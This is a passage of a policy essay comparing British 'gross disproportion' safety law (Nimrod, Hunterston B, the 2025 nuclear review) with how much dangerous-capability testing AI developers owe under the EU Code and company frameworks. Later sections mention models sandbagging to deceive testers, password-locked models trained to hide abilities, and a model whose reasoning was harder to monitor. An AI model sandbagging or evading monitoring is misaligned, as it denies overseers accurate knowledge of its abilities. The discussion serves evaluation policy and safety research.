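Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who expect a search to find nothing have little reason to search hard. A long record is evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about a fire that needs a fuel leak and a hot surface in the same place. Engineers had also changed the aircraft during those years, adding equipment for refuelling in flight and a cooling system that used the hot air.

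He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought safety cases in general had become too long and bureaucratic. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. This would help, although people can hide unfinished work in a short document too.

### What it would have cost to finish

No one on the Nimrod project could have shown that further work on the fire hazard was grossly disproportionate, because that required at least a rough idea of the risk, which they had not properly assessed. Calling the risk tolerable would not have ended the duty to reduce it.

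The calculation for Nimrod would probably have given a very different result from the one for Hunterston B. At HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 per death, preventing the 14 deaths is worth about £31.7 million. If assessing the fire hazard properly had cost £100,000, a disproportion factor of 10 would have made the work compulsory even with only a 1 in 3,170 chance of preventing the accident. Including the value of the aircraft would strengthen the case for the work.

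The two searches had very different costs. EDF could learn more about a reactor only by keeping it shut, whereas BAE's engineers could have finished much of their analysis while the aircraft kept flying. If a proper assessment had then shown that the RAF needed to ground the fleet or alter the aircraft, the ministry would have had to weigh the much larger cost of doing so separately. Including that cost in the cost of the search would have made the search look far more expensive than it was.

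EDF said how many channels it had inspected, estimated the damage in the others and gave reasons for thinking the reactor could run safely for a few more months. It never claimed to have found every cracked brick. ONR's inspectors attended the March 2018 inspection and found gaps in both the 2019 and 2020 safety cases as first submitted. EDF had to fill those gaps before ONR would agree to a restart.

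This did not prevent mistakes. Reactor 3 probably exceeded its allowance because EDF had overlooked that one cracked brick can split another. But the next inspection was already due, and EDF had agreed beforehand which results would keep the reactor shut, so the mistake was discovered before it did any harm.

The Nimrod project team also had a chance to discover its mistake. In November 2004, the same year as BAE's handover, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave considered this a missed warning. If the team had decided in advance that such a failure would reopen the related hazards, it would have had to revisit BAE's entry for the duct, which still called for further work.

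## The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025: the case against gross disproportion

In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton complained that nuclear companies and inspectors in Britain keep reducing risks long after the reductions stop being worth their cost. This is nearly the opposite of the Nimrod engineers' mistake, which was to stop looking too soon. The taskforce considered the industry's safety record excellent, but called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed regulation for much of the expense. One of its 47 recommendations would remove gross disproportion from the legal test.

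### How a duty becomes a ratchet

Fingleton says ALARP sometimes works like a ratchet. The designers of a new plant add some protection and record it in their safety case, and inspectors start to regard it as relevant good practice. The next designers copy it because copying is easier than arguing against it, and perhaps add something of their own. After several rounds, a new plant needs far more protection than the first one did, although the danger is the same.

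Radiation targets have tightened in a similar way. When regulators revised their safety assessment principles in 2006, they lowered the dose targets because the industry had reduced its average doses. ONR acknowledges that the estimates of risk had not changed significantly.

One of these targets is for people outside a nuclear site. HSE regards a 1 in 1 million chance of death each year as broadly acceptable for the public. Regulators also assume that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero. This assumption is the linear no-threshold model. Together, the two figures give the yearly dose at which ONR stops asking for improvements:

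**0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts**

The average person in Britain gets about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton therefore thinks the target is far too cautious. But under the linear model, an extra dose adds the same risk however much radiation a person already gets, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the target is too cautious. Defenders of the target also point out that it only tells inspectors when to stop asking for further reductions. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a level plants must meet, partly because ONR describes such figures in its principles as reflecting "modern standards and expectations".

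A ratchet would be easier to defend in elicitation than in radiation protection, where dose targets became stricter without any discovery that the older ones were worse than they seemed. If one developer finds a method that brings out abilities other tests missed, the older tests were worse than they seemed, and asking other developers to use the new method corrects a mistake. But an AI regulator could also make one company's most expensive test everyone's minimum without checking whether it finds anything.

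### Why companies overspend

A company that thinks its risk is already ALARP can say so and refuse to do more. Fingleton found that companies often do the extra work instead, because they expect it to cost less than persuading the regulator that the work is unnecessary. Inspectors may say that a proposal is not good enough without saying what would be. Some newcomers to the British industry also fear that arguing will damage their reputation with the regulator. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to keep costs down.

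The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* argues that regulators have their own reason for caution, because they take the blame if they approve a design that later fails but lose nothing by asking for another change. The think tank wants to scrap ALARP. It exaggerates in claiming that the test gives no incentive to weigh safety against cost, since cost is half of the test, but it is right about who gets the blame. It points out that France and Finland began building similar reactors much sooner after deciding to. It doesn't mention that both countries finished those reactors more than a decade late, so quick approval isn't enough to get reactors finished on time.

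Fingleton gives two examples from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency filters to the air leaving the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. He calls the change expensive and puts its benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

He doesn't give the cost, but the benefit is small enough to show roughly what the law could have demanded. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters saved each person at most 0.0001 millisieverts. Suppose 10,000 people would otherwise have received that dose every year for 60 years. The number of deaths the filters would avert is:

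**0.0001 × 0.00005 × 10,000 × 60 = 0.003**

The second number is the added chance of fatal cancer per millisievert. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death prevented, the benefit is worth about £6,800. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have had to spend at most £68,000. If the filters cost much more than that, as the word "expensive" suggests, the designers could have refused them under the existing test.

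The second example, described by Fingleton, is the dispute over lifting used fuel. The ABWR keeps its used fuel in a pool high up in the building, which is normal for this kind of reactor, and the design had operators lower heavy casks 21 metres out of the building. Some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a quite different design, had a lifting limit of 30 centimetres, which they treated as relevant good practice. The alternatives included two lifting systems, a major redesign of the building, and ramps, one of which needed a structure 230 metres long. According to Fingleton, these options were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after the dispute had used up a lot of time and money.

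The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, persuaded its regulators to accept less elaborate earthquake protection for a new building. This saved about £94 million in capital costs and nine months.

These cases support Fingleton's complaint about behaviour better than his complaint about the word "gross". The weapons establishment won its argument under the existing law. The ABWR's designers could probably have refused the filters under that law too, and they did keep their fuel pool. Outsiders have only Fingleton's version of events, because the taskforce kept the evidence behind its case studies unpublished so that people would speak openly. A lower legal standard might have made the companies more confident about refusing, but an inspector willing to tell them when they had done enough might have had the same effect.

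AI developers have very different incentives because in most countries they do not need a regulator's permission to release a model, so they have little reason to keep testing to please an inspector. This could change if a regulator gained the power to block releases, and a developer would then need to know in advance what result would end the testing.

### The proposed replacement

Fingleton also objects to the legal basis of the multiplier. Early judges asked whether the trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate" to the risk. Later judges asked for gross disproportion, which Lord Mance called an unjustified gloss in *Baker v Quantum*. Fingleton notes disagreement over whether that remark binds other courts, and wants legislation to settle the question. Legislating for one clear test is reasonable, but the inconsistency between judges doesn't show which test to choose.

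He adds that gross disproportion "is not used internationally" and that Britain is an outlier. This may be true of nuclear regulation, since the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, refers only to proportionate decisions. But the claim is wrong about safety law in general. Ireland's energy regulator uses gross disproportion with a stated multiple, and Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires dutyholders to consider whether a cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

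Under Recommendation 8, the government would make regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act. The question would no longer be whether a measure was grossly disproportionate, but whether it was proportionate to the risk. Six factors would decide this:

1. what kind of hazard it is;
2. how likely the hazard is to occur;
3. how severe the harm could be, and how many people could foreseeably suffer it;
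4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
5. any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator;
6. whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or partly, or change how people carry it out.

The first four are close to what Lord Justice Asquith weighed in 1949. The fifth would give ministers a say in what counts as enough. The sixth closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts in negligence cases consider whether a precaution would stop a desirable activity.

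The list has no multiplier and doesn't say how much weight each factor gets. Many people would read it as a disproportion factor of 1, but the sixth factor on the list could push that below 1. Suppose another month of elicitation would cost a developer £1 million and prevent an expected £2 million of harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the work. Under the new test, the developer could also argue that the delay would keep a useful model from hospitals, a loss it can't count at present, and it might win.

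Recommendation 8 does not mention section 40, so the burden of proof would apparently stay with the employer. Fingleton wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more often, since most of their ALARP arguments include no cost figures. Such analysis would help with a filter whose effect engineers can calculate, but much less with a round of elicitation.

Under Recommendation 6, which concerns small risks, the government would define which nuclear risks are tolerable and which are broadly acceptable. It would then direct ONR (under section 92 of the Energy Act 2013) and the Environment Agency (under section 40 of the Environment Act 1995) to treat a broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The direction would formalise what ONR already does in most cases. The taskforce considered setting a fixed level at which a risk would automatically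 count as ALARP, but chose this presumption instead.

A direction would tell regulators how to act without changing the Act, so a court could presumably still convict a company whose risk was small. An AI regulator could copy the presumption and let developers of plainly weak models stop testing early, but a developer could not use it to skip the tests that show whether its model is weak.

### What the government has done

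In March 2026, the UK government published its plan, *Building our nuclear nation*, in which ministers promised to carry out every recommendation by the end of 2027, as far as Parliament's timetable allows. However, Minhinick points out in a law firm's summary with the same title that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and will not follow some of them exactly.

Recommendation 8 may be one of those. The government plans to use section 15 of the 1974 Act instead of section 50, which is probably a correction, because section 15 contains the power to make regulations and section 50 deals with procedure. The other differences matter more. Fingleton wanted the gross disproportion test replaced. The government notes that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promises a definition, which could leave "grossly" in the test. It also promises to clarify "the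 legal definition of proportionality", taking Fingleton's suggestions into account. It writes of helping employers in the nuclear industry, although the Act covers every employer. The plan therefore leaves unclear whether the government will remove the multiplier, and whether it would also do so for oil companies and chemical plants.

On Recommendation 6, the government asked an expert panel to consider whether a direction about small risks would be appropriate. The panel was not to revise the linear model of radiation risk, the legal dose limits or HSE's general framework. The table shows the plan's main dates and its status in December 2026.

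| Step | Date in the plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reports on tolerable risk | June 2026 | More than 90 days late at the end of September |
| Government consults on the legal test | Summer 2026 | No consultation paper appears to be public |
| Government settles changes to the legal test | End of 2026 | No draft regulations appear to be public |
| ONR revises its guidance | December 2026 | Consultation on a draft ended in September; final version due this month |

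In September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, reviewed all 47 recommendations and found significant progress on only 10, according to Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. The definitions of risk were among those running late. In late November, the government was still aiming for the end of 2027, but Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, described delay as a continuing concern. Companies and inspectors must keep using the Edwards test until regulations change it.

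The regulators have moved faster, because they can change their own guidance without legislation. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that on 17 September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or would change to speed up licensing. ONR also published a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. It states that the law does not prescribe good practice, and lists places where inspectors might find it, from official codes to other industries and countries. An inspector who follows the policy should ask whether a practice is relevant before expecting a company to copy it, which directly addresses the ratchet.

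Revising the safety assessment principles is a larger task. ONR asked for comments between 27 July and 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). Under the draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors should put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle, and should consider an alternative approach on its merits if it is as safe. The draft still treats ALARP and SFAIRP as interchangeable and leaves the case law to ONR's other guidance, so it would not abolish gross disproportion.

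One sentence in the draft allows inspectors to concentrate mainly on the hazard when it is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. This approach would suit capability testing well. An AI regulator that adopted it would spend less time debating the probability that a model can help make a weapon. It would ask what would happen if the model could, and what would then prevent harm.

### Objections and replies

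Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study technology policy at the University of Sussex, reject the government's case for reform in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the government relies on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. They also suggest a military motive, since sustaining Britain's ability to build nuclear submarines costs more than £5 billion a year.

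They have a point about trade-offs. The government says its reforms are "not deregulation" and that any new definition will maintain protection for workers and the public. But if the reform removes the multiplier, some measures that the law now requires will become optional. If no such measures exist, the change will save little money.

The reformers could answer that the money saved would prevent more harm elsewhere. Fingleton estimates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. A safety measure that delays the reactor by a year therefore harms people too. This argument is serious, but it accepts less safety at the plant in exchange for benefits elsewhere, and most of the people who would gain from cleaner air do not live beside the plant.

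The government intends to let ONR take account of climate, economic growth and national security when it regulates. ONR could then consider harm from delay that it currently has to ignore, but a safety regulator would also be weighing benefits that ministers are keen to promote. ONR (2026) announced that its sponsorship would move on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which is responsible for nuclear policy. Fingleton had recorded worries that such a move could weaken ONR's independence, but made no recommendation on it. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, has welcomed the reforms and says that the safety of workers and the public remains central to its work. An AI safety regulator inside a ministry for AI growth would face the same doubt about its independence.

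Unions represent many of the people whose protection is at stake, and at least one reacted favourably. The UK government's press release *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* includes support from Charlotte Brumpton-Childs of the GMB union. She spoke about jobs and affordable energy but did not mention the legal test, so we can infer little from her statement about how the union would respond to a lower standard of protection. The government has promised to consult unions before it changes the law.

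The Nuclear Industry Association welcomed the plan to update what it called "50-year old frameworks for proportional regulation". Some safety professionals also think present practice has gone too far. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* warns that excessive vigilance and paperwork are themselves dangerous, because workers in very safe, heavily documented plants may become expert at passing audits while losing their sense of the plant. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about long safety cases after the Nimrod disaster. These concerns are a good reason to shorten the documents, as Fingleton also recommends, but a company can write a short safety case under either legal test.

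In his foreword to the plan, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave the rule that a decision should not proceed if it adds cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit". Gross disproportion already rules out most such decisions. The two tests differ over measures that have a real benefit but cost several times its estimated value. None of Fingleton's published cases is clearly such a measure.

### The American proposal

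In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, which American companies have had to meet in addition to fixed legal limits. ONR regards ALARA as broadly equivalent to ALARP. The proposal followed an executive order on reforming the NRC. Fingleton noted that the order signalled a move away from both ALARA and the linear model of radiation risk.

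A dose limit is the highest dose a company may allow, and ALARA requires the company to keep reducing doses below it. Critics fear that doses will rise towards the limits once ALARA is removed. The yearly limit for workers has long been 50 millisieverts in the United States and is 20 in Britain. The table applies the linear model, at 5% per sievert, to someone who receives the same dose every year for 40 years.

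| Dose each year | Total dose | Added chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisievert | 40 millisieverts | 0.2% |
| 20 millisieverts | 800 millisieverts | 4% |
| 50 millisieverts | 2,000 millisieverts | 10% |

Few workers would come near the last row even without ALARA, because employers also have to think about lawsuits and recruitment. Critics of the linear model would add that it overstates the danger of small doses, some of which may be harmless. That argument is stronger for a plant's neighbours than for a worker who accumulates hundreds of millisieverts. The table shows the gap between ordinary good practice and the legal limit, and defenders of ALARA fear that without it employers will let doses rise towards the limit.

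Britain's reform is milder. The government is keeping its dose limits and the linear model, and under Recommendation 8 a company would still have to take every proportionate measure to reduce doses below the limits. The American proposal would remove the general duty to reduce doses further once a company meets the limit. An AI law that consisted only of a fixed list of capability tests would likewise impose no general duty to do more than the list required.

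## The EU Code of Practice and company frameworks: what is now asked of capability testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Every developer that signs it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

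Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act in another way, much as a British dutyholder may depart from relevant good practice.

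### What the Code requires of elicitation

Companies that sign the Code promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk that testing underestimates what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code's examples of methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, scaffolds and more computing power for each attempt.

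The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. This is a more demanding standard than good practice, which is all that British regulators normally ask for. Under the Code, a developer that tested as thoroughly as all its competitors could still fall short if researchers had published a better method. A material improvement in evaluation methods can also require the developer to reassess a model that is already on the market.

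At a minimum, a developer must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios the developer has identified. It must also test the model as customers are likely to use it, with equivalent tools and scaffolds. This includes setups that people already use with similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model.

The only testing effort the Code quantifies is time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, including designing, running and analysing the tests. Computing budgets, staff and engineering support must be "adequate", a word the Code does not define. Independent external evaluators must usually test the model as well, and they too need adequate access and time.

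The Code also does not describe how capable the misusers are. It does describe people who might steal a model, comparing them to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If a developer assumed the same opponents for elicitation and took "several months" to mean three, it would have to match 30 person-months of work. Five testers working for 20 business days would supply about five person-months. The developer would have to show that its testers' advantages, such as not having to hide what they are doing, made up for the difference.

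In a loss-of-control scenario, there may be no misuser whose elicitation efforts the developer can try to match. That leaves only the general instruction to minimise under-elicitation, which gives no obvious stopping point.

The developer must report its testing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain how the developer elicited and scored the model, and what resources each evaluation team had. It must include all relevant results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. EDF did something similar at Hunterston B when it agreed beforehand how many newly cracked bricks would keep a reactor shut.

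However, the developer does not have to list the methods it considered and rejected, and the Code has no direct counterpart to ONR's first question to a dutyholder, which is what more could be done. Developers must keep track of "key decisions" and justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. These requirements might cover a decision to stop testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that developers need not identify such choices as decisions when they disclose them. It proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make a judgement, so that it can compare their choices. This would show which company stops testing unusually early, but by design it would not set a standard for when to stop.

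### Whether cost can excuse further testing

Nothing in the chapter allows a developer to stop testing because the next round of elicitation would cost too much. The table lists the passages that come closest to allowing this.

| What the Code allows | When | Does cost matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Less scrutiny | The risk is lower | No |
| A less advanced method | It can conclusively rule out the risk | No |
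| No external evaluation | The model is no more dangerous than one already assessed | No |
| No external evaluation | The developer searched early but found no qualified evaluator | No, but the developer must allow for the added uncertainty |
| A more efficient alternative | It is at least as safe | Only in choosing between equally safe methods |
| A less detailed report | The developer is a small or medium-sized company | Indirectly, through the company's size |

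It is hard for a developer to match its testing to a model's risk when it still needs the tests to learn how dangerous the model is. The exemption for similar models avoids this problem by relying on evidence that already exists, as ONR did when it accepted a small sample from Reactor 4 at Hunterston B.

A court could still bring cost into the Code. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Suitability and necessity are two of the tests EU courts use to decide whether a measure is proportionate. The definition omits a third test they sometimes apply, whether the burden is excessive compared with the aim. But proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so a developer facing a fine could still argue that the burden was excessive. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes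 account of this principle when interpreting another of the Code's requirements, that developers give their risk managers appropriate money, staff and computing power. If a court did the same for elicitation, it would have to set its own threshold for excessive cost, because the Code has no equivalent of gross disproportion.

The Code requires developers to define levels of capability, which it calls tiers, and to explain how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must also leave a safety margin to account for possible under-elicitation.

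Suppose a developer decides that a model that can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Its own model completes 35%. If later elicitation has never added more than 10 percentage points to the scores of similar models, the developer can assume a true figure of up to 45% and release the model. If later elicitation has added as much as 20 points, the figure could be 55%, and the developer must either add safeguards or find evidence for a smaller margin. The margin and a disproportion factor both protect people from an estimate that is too low, but only the disproportion factor depends on what the next test would cost.

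### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

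For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If skipping a €2 million round of tests raised the chance of that fine by more than 1 in 300, the company would save money on average by running the tests. The fine gives developers a financial reason to test even if no one is harmed, but only if the AI Office can tell when testing was inadequate.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if these are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that the Office can draw on. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s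 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, who want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results because the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. This is the right priority for elicitation, because a developer's report can show that it used a respectable method, but the best evidence that it missed a capability would be another team finding that capability. The AI Office is still working out how to check results, and in the European Commission's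 *Call for participants* it asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

### What the companies require of themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a model that reaches High must have safeguards before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

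OpenAI combines cheap automated tests with less frequent "Deep Dives", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version. OpenAI aims to draw out every capability that the relevant attacker could, using a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but the framework does not specify how far the model's true capability might exceed that bound or how many rounds would bring the two close together.

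Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a test should trigger an alert before a model reaches that level. Its evaluators try to give the model the scaffolds that later users are likely to build. If models are improving faster than expected, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require evidence that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports and published safety plans. The argument that Anthropic had tested enough would now be found in those reports.

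The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published practice of eight developers with the Code's rule on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results over five attempts in some of its tests on biological and other weapons. (A token limit caps how much text a model can read and write, and so how long it can work.) Such a comparison can show which methods a company used, but a company that fine-tunes a model for an afternoon may be rated the same as one that does so for a month.

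None of the three companies appears to have published a rule that ends testing because another round would cost too much. The closest provision in OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This provision does not shorten testing for dangerous capabilities. The AI Office wants developers to use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

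American state laws give some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but sets no standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely. A developer that promised only modest testing and did it would probably comply with the testing provisions of either law.

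### Assuming the worst instead of testing further

Companies have often avoided deciding how much testing is enough by treating a model as if it had the dangerous capability being tested for. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber-attacks, again as a precaution.

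In August 2026 OpenAI extended this reasoning to its highest threshold. After testing an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, and consulting experts, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called the evidence preliminary, but the company was already strengthening its monitoring and containment of models during training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later.

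Under a precautionary rating, a developer with inconclusive test results must apply safeguards until tests have ruled out the dangerous ability. If safeguards were required only after tests had found the ability, the developer could release the model without them. Section 40 of the British Act has a similar effect to a precautionary rating because it reverses the burden of proof.

Further testing is then worth paying for only if it might let the developer do without the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost £10 million, and another month of tests would cost £2 million with a 10% chance of clearing the model. The tests would save £1 million on average, which is less than they cost, so the developer does better to install the safeguards and stop testing. With a 30% chance of clearing the model, the expected saving would be £3 million and the tests would be worth running. Either choice protects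 the public even though the developer decides in its own interest, provided that the safeguards work and the tests don't clear a dangerous model by mistake.

The Code requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, and to do so more thoroughly the more their case depends on them. So a developer that stops looking for a dangerous ability must then look for ways around its safeguards, and it needs a reason to stop that search too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Astra shows how difficult this can be. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard.

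A precautionary rating also settles only the threshold it applies to. Once OpenAI had treated a model as High, it no longer needed to confirm that rating, but it still had to find out whether the model was Critical.

The method is least useful for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold. OpenAI had to rely on this testing being thorough, because it could not fall back on safeguards if it had missed a dangerous capability.

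### What extra effort has found

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the best single run completed 22 steps.

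The researchers found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, without a plateau, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. The table shows what would happen if this continued far beyond the budgets they tried. It assumes a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gains 6 more from each tenfold increase, at an invented price of £5 per million tokens.

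| Tokens for each attempt | Cost | Steps completed | Cost of each extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | £50 | 10 | – |
| 100 million | £500 | 16 | £75 |
| 1 billion | £5,000 | 22 | £750 |
| 10 billion | £50,000 | 28 | £7,500 |

Each extra step costs ten times as much as at the previous budget. If every step were equally important, the cost would eventually become grossly disproportionate under ALARP, even without a plateau. But steps in a cyber-attack are not equally important, and the last few may give the attacker control of the network. Even £50,000 is very little compared with the harm that a serious attack could do. At these prices, a developer could hardly refuse a larger token budget on grounds of cost, although it might have a better case for refusing months of skilled work.

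Skilled work can bring large gains too. Turtayev and colleagues, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), reached 95% on a set of beginner hacking puzzles by improving the prompts, giving the model tools and allowing several attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Differences between the models probably explain part of the gap, but treating the 29% as a ceiling would have been a serious mistake.

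A broader survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023), measured such gains by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are three years old, and developers now build many of the techniques into their models before testing, so the remaining gains may be smaller.

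None of these comparisons measures how much ability even the best elicitation missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully. This is encouraging, but a weakness that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that arises by itself. Fine-tuning also requires good demonstrations, which evaluators may not have for a task that no one has safely performed.

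The measured return also depends on how evaluators score the attempts. In certain capability tests, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 30, fails in 50 and refuses in 20. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 37.5% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as successes. With a capability threshold of 40%, only the last method would trigger safeguards.

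METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a much larger effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR did not consider the figures robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours. Still, the highest figure is almost 25 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

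A developer that chose its scoring after seeing the results could therefore make a round of elicitation look very productive or nearly useless, so developers would have to choose the scoring before the round began.

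## A worked case: whether to pay for another round of elicitation

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question". It describes a cautious rule under which a developer would put in more effort than a likely attacker, but says this would probably waste effort. Under the gross disproportion test, the developer would decide one round at a time whether to do more.

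### The value of one more round

The benefit of a round depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, given that every round so far has found nothing.
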